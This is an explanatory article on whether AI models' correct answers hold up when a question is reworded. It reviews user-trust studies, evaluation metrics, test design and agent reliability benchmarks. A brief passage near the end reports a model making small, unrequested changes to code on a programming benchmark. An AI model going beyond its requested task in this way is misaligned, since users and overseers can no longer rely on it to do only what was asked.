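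A failure on a variant shows that the user defined the task too broadly. Someone who sees a model solve the football puzzle may trust it to solve any puzzle about people trading places. If it then fails when the positions change, it was never trustworthy for that task, although it may be trustworthy for a narrower one. Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical model that does well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, though the task looks the same to the user.

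A more useful contract states a success rate, such as getting nine in ten rewordings of a school arithmetic problem right. Narrowing the contract to the exact wording that worked doesn't help much, because the user already has that answer. A single failure disproves "always" but is weak evidence against "nine times in ten". After solving the original GSM8K problem, GPT-4.1 got a given paraphrase right roughly 92 to 95% of the time, which would satisfy a contract for nine in ten but not one for every rewording.

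A contract can also list known exceptions. Jacovi and colleagues point out that users who know which kinds of input a model gets right can reasonably trust it on those inputs, even if it is right only half the time overall.

### Relying too much and too little

A single failure on a variant can move a user from over-reliance, which means acting on a system's wrong answers, to under-reliance, which means rejecting or not seeking its correct ones. Before the failure, the user accepts the system's answers to every rewording, including those it gets wrong. Afterwards, the user may stop using the system even for questions it handles well.

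Whether it is worse to accept every answer or to give up on the model depends on how well the user would do without it. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 questions right and a user working alone would get 80. The user would make 3 errors by accepting every answer and 20 by giving up on the model, so the user should keep relying on it unless one of its errors does nearly seven times as much harm as one of the user's own. An expert who would get 99 right alone would do worse by accepting every answer.

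In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found over-reliance much more common than under-reliance among 16 people answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT's help. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. High trust can also accompany poor prediction, as in Schuff and colleagues' test of a program that was wrong half the time.

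### Why users seldom see a variant failure

Someone who asks a question only once can't learn that the wording mattered, because they see the answer to just one wording. If the answer is right, they have no sign that another wording would have failed, and if it is wrong, they don't see the right answer that a rewording would have produced.

Even ordinary errors can take a long time to appear. Suppose a user asks each question in only one wording, and the system has an independent 3% chance of failing on each. On average, the first failure comes at about the 33rd question (1/0.03). Half of users will have seen a failure by the 23rd question, but 37% will have seen none after 33, and about 5% none after 100.

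The user must also recognise the error. If *p* is the failure rate and *r* the chance of recognising a failure, the user first recognises one after an average of 1/(*p* × *r*) questions. With a 3% failure rate and a one-in-five chance of recognition, that is about 167 questions, and the user will have accepted about four wrong answers by then.

There are good reasons to think *r* is often low. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice can take a long time to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

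Many people also don't check the answers they get. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people links to sources with half of the answers, and 189 of them never opened a link.

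So a user can see a long run of apparent successes without noticing that some were failures. This might help explain why the Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among those who used it less. But trusting it more may instead have led students to use it more.

### What feedback changes

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time (the helpful assistant), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many people it persuaded.

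Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In two experiments, with 123 and 128 people, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In a third, the researchers assigned this feedback at random, and the last question was one that participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Anyone who then changed their mind gave up a right answer. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

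| Last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

This comes close to a test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, which is to measure trust, change the system's real trustworthiness and measure trust again. With feedback, the share of people persuaded was 34 to 46 percentage points higher for the helpful assistant than for the unhelpful one, so people's trust partly depended on the assistant's accuracy. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

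People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and feedback mostly reduced their trust. When the mixed assistant disagreed with participants who got feedback, it persuaded 77% of them in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth.

Trust explains only part of the 61% switching rate for an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Participants had been close to guessing on the last question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Switching also reflects how persuasive the arguments were. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a one-line recommendation switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

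The design also removed a clue that people can usually use to judge an assistant, which is whether it agrees with facts they are sure of. The researchers chose the earlier questions so that participants were confidently right about half and confidently wrong about the other half, so their own beliefs could not help them judge the answers. Confident beliefs are presumably right more often in daily life, so users without feedback may do somewhat better than these students did.

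These experiments studied errors in general, and no participant saw a reworded question. But participants who got no feedback relied as much on an assistant that was always wrong as on one that was always right. Users without feedback are therefore unlikely to notice that a system fails on three wordings in a hundred, unless they happen to ask the same question twice in different words.

### Trust that follows agreement

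When people can't check an answer, they may judge a system by whether it agrees with them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a moral situation, with an AI system's verdict and its reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

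Trust correlated strongly with agreement (*r* = 0.82) and less strongly, and negatively, with reporting an error (*r* = −0.45). People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Average trust was higher for sound reasoning (3.2 out of 7) than for flawed reasoning (between 2.2 and 2.9).

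Park and colleagues treat the link between trust and agreement as a failure of scrutiny. That seems too harsh for moral questions, which have no answer key. Someone who is confident in their own judgement has some reason to trust a system that shares it. The correlation is also between two ratings that each participant gave one after the other, so it can't show that agreement caused the trust.

This study's trust question is about "similar judgments", so participants were making much the same inference as a user who goes from an original item to a variant, though the study doesn't test small variants either. They made this inference after one case, and how far they extended their trust was correlated with whether they liked the verdict. The study didn't test whether the system would have done well on similar cases.

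### Do people abandon a system after an error?

Ryser and colleagues asked 187 ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations (outputs that sound plausible but are false) had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

The 49% is a share of all respondents, and only 68% of them said they had ever come across a hallucination. Among that 68%, the share whose trust was unchanged could be anywhere from a quarter, if everyone else also reported unchanged trust, to nearly three quarters, if nobody else did. Some people lost trust only after seeing an example in the survey itself.

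Unchanged trust can also be sensible in someone who already expected errors. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. The survey relied on self-reports and asked about false answers in general, not about errors on reworded questions.

Older research found a much stronger reaction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to tie their rewards to forecasts from either a statistical program or a person. Those who had watched the program perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the program faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

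That is under-reliance, and it can be harmful. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use forecasting programs, although the firms that did made fewer errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for ways to reduce under-reliance and found that people will use an imperfect program if they can modify it even slightly. Chatbot users can reword a question or edit an answer, which might make them more forgiving too.

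Later studies have found both this aversion and its opposite, in which people trust a program's advice too much. Jones and colleagues' last experiment, with 263 decision-makers, showed signs of both. Participants discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another person, and learned the correct answer every time. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, their final answer matched the model's 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%.

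In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been wrong half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the model gained more from a good record. One could equally say that errors lowered the model's success rate by 35 percentage points and the humans' by 6, which fits the older finding that people forgive programs less readily than they forgive other people. Even so, the model did at least as well as the humans when both had poor records.

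The comparison measures more than attitudes to machines. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a model or a person. Nearly all of those talking to the model guessed correctly, while those talking to a person did no better than chance. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the people's.

Which of the two mistakes users make therefore probably depends on whether they notice the failure. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see how the program's forecasts turned out. Respondents in Vafa and colleagues' survey, where wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones, also saw whether each answer was correct. Users who notice a variant failure may well abandon a system that is usually right, while those who miss it will trust the system as much as before, which is often too much.

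### Two answers that disagree

When a system gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, the inconsistency can alert a user to an error without any outside feedback. The user gets no such warning when the system repeats its old answer after an edit that should have changed it.

Some of the 16 participants in Kim and colleagues' first study happened to get inconsistent answers from ChatGPT when they repeated a question, asked a similar one, or challenged its answer. One said, "I don't trust it as much", and submitted a different answer. Another wanted to know whether Tesla had presented its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant kept asking about individual facts and reached the right answer. Both were reacting to something very like a variant failure, but these are anecdotes from a handful of sessions.

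None of the controlled experiments measured people's trust before and after showing them a right answer to a question and then a wrong answer to a rewording of it, though three came close.

In their experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues looked at contradictions within a single reply. One reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The share of people who agreed with a wrong answer was 83.3% when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra confidence that an explanation creates. However, only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so other features of those three questions may have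 contributed.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had reworded questions in a preliminary study to see how ChatGPT's answers vary, but the participants saw several answers to a single question.

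Contradictory passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability and made them less willing to give up their own answer. When people saw a single passage or passages that all agreed, 54 of the 57 whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer. When two of three passages agreed and the third did not, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. The difference may be partly because the third passage sometimes supported the person's original answer.

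Contradictions between two passages also improved people's scores on questions about the content, after adjusting for how many passages were correct. Several people said the conflict had made them read more carefully. With three passages, the improvement was not significant.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people one GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, one participant who had seen conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took differing answers about who invented the light bulb as a sign that the model had wide knowledge.

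Some people became more trusting when the answers agreed. One said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." The study's logic puzzle shows how that trust can be misplaced. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa and Olive are each the youngest in theirs, and Clarissa has a brother while Olive has a sister. The question is which of the three has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies in the published example begin by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

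## Evaluations that test whether success carries over

Suppose a tester asks two systems the same 100 questions, each in five versions, the original and four rewordings. The steady system gets all five versions of 80 questions right and all five versions of the other 20 wrong. The patchy system has an 80% chance of getting each version right, regardless of how it answered the others. Both systems score about 80% on the originals and on the rewordings, so comparing those averages shows no difference between them.

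| | Steady system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Conditional accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| All-versions accuracy | 80% | 33% |
| Questions with at least one version right | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Questions with most versions right | 80% | 94% |

After one right answer from the steady system, a user can count on it for every other version of that question, whereas a right answer from the patchy system leaves its chance on the next version at 80%. Someone who tried each question once, and then relied on the system only for the questions it had got right, would get correct answers 100% of the time from the steady system and 80% of the time from the patchy one. Human-deployed performance would reflect this difference.

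The patchy system is better for a user who can ask all five versions of a question and take the majority answer. That user would be right 94% of the time with the patchy system, compared with 80% with the steady one.

### When the average is enough

Average accuracy is sometimes enough. Suppose a company passes 10,000 customer questions to a system, each once and in the customer's own words, and every wrong answer costs the company the same amount. Either system will make about 2,000 errors, and the total cost won't depend on which questions the system gets wrong.

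Failures on small variants matter more when somebody uses one answer to decide whether to trust the next, or when nobody checks the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues study agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a database, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone.

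Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right will also be reliable, but consider this irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. How relevant it is depends on the test. Average accuracy is nearly enough to show whether success carries over on a benchmark that models have almost mastered, but much less so on a harder one. By the earlier formula, scores of 99% on the originals and on one variant of each guarantee a conditional accuracy of about 99% or more, while scores of 80% allow anything from 75% to 100%.

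### A fuller test

A test of whether success carries over takes more steps than an ordinary benchmark:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, and choose items like the questions users will bring.
2. Write variants of each item before seeing any model's output, and keep those that users judge to be the same task.
3. Check the correct answer to every version, and check that the scoring program can read the replies.
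4. Ask each version several times, to separate the effect of wording from chance.
5. Have people answer the same versions.
6. Show other people how the system did on the original, and have them predict how it will do on each variant.
7. Report conditional accuracy, all-versions accuracy with the number of versions, and the loss on the worst-affected tenth of items.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. For a factual question, for example, the tester has to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

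Faulty test questions can make a system appear to fail. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy was considerably higher on those, and their confidence matched their results more closely. Such faults are common even in demanding tests. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark because the wording was ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

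To measure the effect of wording alone, testers must keep everything else the same across variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what that includes: the task, the content of the benchmark question, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring.

An earlier test, *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), gave nine open models the same questions with ten different prompts. The researchers excluded one prompt, which demanded a single-letter reply, from their analysis because it greatly lowered every model's accuracy on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of the remaining prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others did not. Across these prompts, accuracy on MMLU-Pro still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model, but some of that variation probably came from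 how much reasoning each prompt allowed.

Scoring can fail on a single wording too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an experiment in which Mistral-7B-Instruct had to state its confidence in its answers. When the model classified film reviews, a program could read at least 94% of these statements with three variations of the prompt, but only 0.2% with a paraphrase. A tester who counted unreadable replies as errors would have concluded that the paraphrase had ruined the model's judgement. It is safer to report unreadable replies separately from errors.

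The set should also include variants that call for a different answer, such as contrast sets.

### Deciding which variants to write

CheckList, a testing method by Ribeiro and colleagues, helps testers think of variants they might miss. It is a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. Two are the invariance and directional tests described earlier. The third is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple questions about one ability. Testers can produce hundreds of these questions by swapping other negations, verbs and nouns into a template such as "I didn't love the food".

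In late 2019, the researchers tried such tests on programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate the mood of a text. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three programs failed 90% to 100% of the time. Two research models had correctly rated more than 91% of the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark, but they also failed many simple negation tests. The benchmark evidently did not require much understanding of negation.

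In another test, researchers gave a version of BERT short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but it was wrong only 3.2% of the time when the researchers swapped the male and female names. A user who saw only the second kind of text would have thought very well of the model, even though it was mostly following a stereotype.

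These programs are long out of date, but the method's benefits to testers are still relevant. Microsoft's team had already tested its program extensively and fixed errors that customers reported. In about five hours with CheckList, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many errors it hadn't known about.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 errors they considered worth fixing. Those who had a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between the last two figures could be chance, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, which takes almost no effort to provide.

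CheckList reports a failure rate for each kind of test, which shows a developer what to fix. To turn an invariance test into a measure of conditional accuracy, the tester also has to record whether the system got the original right.

### Separating wording from chance

Repeated runs show where a system's errors come from. Let *A* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of *A* into two parts, one from differences between questions *x* and one from randomness in the answers to the same question:

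Var(*A*) = Varₓ(E[*A* | *x*]) + Eₓ(Var[*A* | *x*]).

The steady and patchy systems both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This variance comes entirely from differences between questions in the steady system, but not at all in the patchy system.

The patchy system's errors could still depend on wording, like those of the wording system described earlier, or on chance, like those of the random system. To separate these effects, *Brittlebench* (2026) describes splitting the variation in results into three parts, for questions, rewordings and runs. Its main results use only two parts and so combine the effect of rewording with that of chance, which is why the paper treats its figure for the effect of prompts as an upper limit.

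Chance can account for much of the disagreement between a model's answers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically answered only 50 to 85% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized ones seemed much more consistent. In a similar test by Nalbandyan and colleagues, with five runs per question, Llama 3.1 405B gave the same answer every time to only 73.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, although its average accuracy hardly changed from run to run. Someone who had instead run five paraphrases once each could easily have attributed all of that disagreement to the wording.

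The same problem affects open-ended work. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in models' output to differences between runs with the same prompt.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) gives a good example of how to check whether a loss of accuracy is due to chance. The researchers tested systems that look up documents before answering, and repeated the whole test three times. The loss of accuracy when people rewrote the questions was large compared with the differences between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

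With repeated runs, the tester can estimate conditional accuracy as a user would experience it. Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the chance that the system gets the original of item *i* right, and *v*ᵢ its average chance on the variants of that item. Conditional accuracy is then

Σᵢ *s*ᵢ₀ *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ₀.

Conditional accuracy weights each item by how often the system answers the original question correctly. Suppose a system always answers one original correctly and gets 90% of its variants right. It answers another original correctly half the time and gets 30% of its variants right. Its conditional accuracy is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5, or 70%.

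A few successful runs can't show that a system is reliable with a particular wording. If it has an 80% chance of success on each run, it will still succeed on five runs out of five about a third of the time.

### The number of versions

All-versions accuracy depends heavily on how many versions the tester writes. Suppose a system gets 95% of all versions right. If its errors fall at random, it gets every version of a question right 77% of the time when there are five versions and 60% when there are ten. Its errors might instead be concentrated in a tenth of the questions, so that it has a 50% chance on each version of those and always succeeds on the rest. The table compares the two cases.

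| Versions per question | All-versions accuracy, errors at random | All-versions accuracy, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |

A strict score is nearly meaningless without the number of versions of each question tested. It is more useful to report the score for several numbers of versions. If the score levels off as versions are added, the system answers most questions correctly in any wording of the kind tested. If it keeps falling, almost any question can fail in some wording.

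The strict score also overstates the risk for a user who rewords a question once, as GPT-4.1's results showed. Testers can avoid misleading readers by reporting average accuracy on the paraphrases alongside the strict score, as Faghih and colleagues do.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to decide how many rewordings a test needs, though for a different purpose. They want the average score, and its variance across rewordings, to be close to what a tester would get from every possible rewording. In their definition, a sample of *n* rewordings is reliable if

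P(|μ(*S′*) − μ(*S*)| > ε) < δ,

where *S* is the set of all rewordings that keep the meaning, *S′* is the sample, and μ is the average or the variance. They suggest an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.1, so that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time.

Nobody can list every rewording, so the method approximates the full set with 100. The tester runs one fairly cheap model on all 100 and treats the result as the truth, then draws smaller samples from them to find the smallest size at which the estimates are nearly always close enough to that result. The tester runs every other model on that number of rewordings and reports the spread of each model's scores as well as the average.

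Lior and colleagues applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' scores often overlapped so much that a tester could have changed their ranking by picking a suitable prompt. The number of rewordings needed varied with the model and the benchmark. The number estimated with a small Llama model was high enough for a much larger one, so testers may be able to save money this way.

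However, the recipe stabilises an average, which can't be used to tell the steady system from the patchy one. On 100 questions, the patchy system's score would vary between rewordings with a standard deviation of four points, and a tester would need about 43 rewordings to estimate its average within one point. On 10,000 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.4 points and a single rewording would be enough, but the system would be just as unpredictable on each question. Lior and colleagues leave the effect of the number of questions to future research. Their recipe also treats all rewordings as equally likely, although users favour some phrasings.

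### People's answers and people's predictions

Testing people on the same variants shows how much of a system's drop in accuracy comes from the variants being harder or from ordinary carelessness. If people who get the original right also get 97% of the variants right, and the system gets 92%, only five of the system's eight lost points are a weakness compared with people. The people tested should resemble the system's users.

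Conditional accuracy is awkward to measure in people, because the same person has to answer both versions and will remember the first. Giving each version to a different group avoids this but gives only the average accuracy on each version. A tester could instead wait some days between the two versions and mix them with many other questions.

The prediction step measures how people generalize from the system's answer to one question to its performance on variants. Participants see the original question and the system's answer, learn whether it was right, and estimate the chance that the system will get each variant right. Another group makes the estimates without seeing the answer, and comparing the two groups shows how much of people's confidence comes from that answer. A third group could see the answer without learning whether it was right, as often happens in real use.

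Suppose the system gets 92% of the variants right after answering the original correctly, while people's estimates of its chance of success average 99%. They are overconfident by seven points. But people whose estimates average 92% may still be unable to tell which variants will fail, so the tester also needs the average squared difference between each estimate and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Someone who always answers 92% would score 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074, and someone who always answers 100% would score 0.080. Only people who score clearly below 0.074 have shown that they can tell risky variants from safe ones.

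The system should fail on the variants in this step about as often as it fails on variants in ordinary use. If the tester picks mostly variants that the system gets wrong, anyone who expects success will appear to have poor judgment, even if that expectation would usually be right in practice.

Existing studies cover only parts of this. Few of Vafa and colleagues' question pairs could have been small variants of each other, and Hong and Roth's participants predicted what GPT-4 would answer, not whether it would be correct. Rabanser and colleagues list whether users accurately perceive an agent's reliability as an open question.

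### Testing agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on agents. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent did every task five times and also got five paraphrases of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried user, as in "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is".

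They measured outcome consistency, the tendency to succeed or fail every time on the same task, as

(1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ the share of runs in which the agent completed task *t*. A task that the agent always or never completes adds 1 to the sum, and one that it completes half the time adds 0. With enough runs, the steady system would score 1 and the patchy system 0.36. An agent that failed everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs per task also make erratic agents look somewhat better than they are, since one that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

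Consistency was modest for all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can do a task in more ways.

Prompt robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. It varied widely between models, although most handled failing tools and changed data formats well. The newest models did modestly better than older ones. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the paraphrased τ-bench tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the results differ because a customer-service agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and move further from the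 answer with every step.

This ratio isn't conditional accuracy, because an agent that completed half the originals, then completed only the paraphrases of the other half, would still have a perfect prompt robustness of 1. Faulty paraphrases may also account for some of the losses. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the meaning, but the only filter in the published procedure removes texts of fewer than ten characters. Faghih and colleagues used much stricter checks and still had some faulty paraphrases.

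"Predictability" in this study refers to the agent's own confidence, not to people's forecasts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The main measure is

1 − (1/*T*) Σₜ (*c*ₜ − *y*ₜ)²,

where *c*ₜ is the confidence as a fraction and *y*ₜ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The patchy system could do no better than 0.84, by always reporting 80%. The steady system could reach 1 if it reported full confidence on the questions it can answer and none on the others.

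Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, especially for Claude models. On GAIA, though, newer models' confidence was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was about as useful as a random number for deciding which results to check, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. These comparisons are rough because there were only 26 tasks.

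The paper's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. It measures reliability with an overall score, in which outcome consistency and prompt robustness each count for only a ninth. Other parts of the score penalise an agent if the order of its steps or its computing time varies between runs. This variation matters to a company that audits its agents or pays for their computing, but it may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer. The separate results for consistency and rewording are better evidence on whether success carries over, and they also show only modest progress.

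### What a clean result proves

A system that passes many variants may still fail on the next one. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about their own fairness tests. The three commercial programs correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, which shows only that any unfairness in the programs was not severe enough to make them fail such simple tests.

A test can still put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a system answers *n* randomly drawn variants without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on variants of that kind is below about 3/*n*. For 300 variants, the limit is 1%. For five variants of a single question, the exact limit is 45%. Error-free results can therefore support a claim about a kind of variant, such as paraphrases of school arithmetic problems, well before there are enough variants of any particular question to support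 a claim about it. The limit applies only to variants from the same source as those tested. Paraphrases written by one language model, for example, may all lack the phrasing that causes errors.

Another difficulty is that developers may train on published variants, deliberately or not. A better score on those variants may then not carry over to others, as happened with the picture systems trained on one program's follow-up questions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions for each test, and warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying weakness.

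New material may also be in a model's training data. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from papers that appeared in June 2026, the month the model's training data ends, and could not rule out that the data included some of them. Keeping variants private protects them better, but then outsiders can't check whether they are fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a sample, keep the rest private, and replace the set from time to time.

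### Keeping the cost down

A test with 500 items, five variants of each and ten runs of every version, including the original, needs 30,000 answers, compared with 500 for an ordinary benchmark. Nalbandyan and colleagues limited themselves to three benchmarks because of the computing required. Long tasks require far more. The strongest models can work for close to 20 hours on each task in FrontierSWE, a set of 34 engineering and research projects. At that rate, the same design would take about 40,000 hours of running time for one model.

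Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after the model, the prompt or the tools change, so testers have to retest whatever the change affects.

Some measures don't need the full design. A tester can estimate conditional accuracy, for example, by asking 1,000 original questions once each, along with one variant of each. If the system gets 800 originals right and answers 92% of their variants correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. This takes only twice as many questions as an ordinary test, plus the work of writing and checking the variants. It also matches the situation of a user who has seen one right answer and now asks a reworded question.

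Testers need repeated runs to tell whether wording or chance caused the failures, and to measure the worst-affected tenth. They could save money by repeating only the items on which the two answers differed, as long as the estimate for those items uses only the new runs. Lior and colleagues found that a cheaper model can help set the number of rewordings. It can't identify the risky questions, however, because those differed from model to model in the gibberish tests.

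### What developers' documents report

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers repeated runs much better than it covers reworded questions. By default, its capability scores are averages over five attempts. It also reports the spread of results on FrontierSWE, where Fable 5.1 failed outright in 5% of attempts and scored above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 38%.

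The most informative example is Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% of them on average, with ten attempts at each task. On about two thirds of the tasks, any given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This pattern is closer to the steady system than to the patchy one.

The published margin of error supports this. If every task had the same 52.6% chance of success, the standard error over 700 attempts would be about 1.9 points. If the model completed each task either every time or never, the standard error would be about 6 points. Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested, and concludes that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

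This is compatible with the modest consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. A task that an agent completes 80% of the time counts toward Anthropic's two thirds, but it adds only 0.36 to the measure of outcome consistency. An agent that fails one time in five is also still far from reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

All these attempts used the same wording. The document's table of contents lists no test of the model's capabilities on reworded tasks. The table of contents in Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview lists none either, although it lists a section on contamination, the presence of test questions in training data.

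One result in the September document does show that instructions can matter. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort settings by making small, unrequested changes. Adding an instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but the scores Anthropic published are from runs without it. The instruction added a requirement, so the prompt that included it was not a paraphrase of the original.

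Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench-Science task ten times. If five of those runs had used checked rewordings of the task, the ten runs would also have shown whether the model's success with one wording carries over to others.
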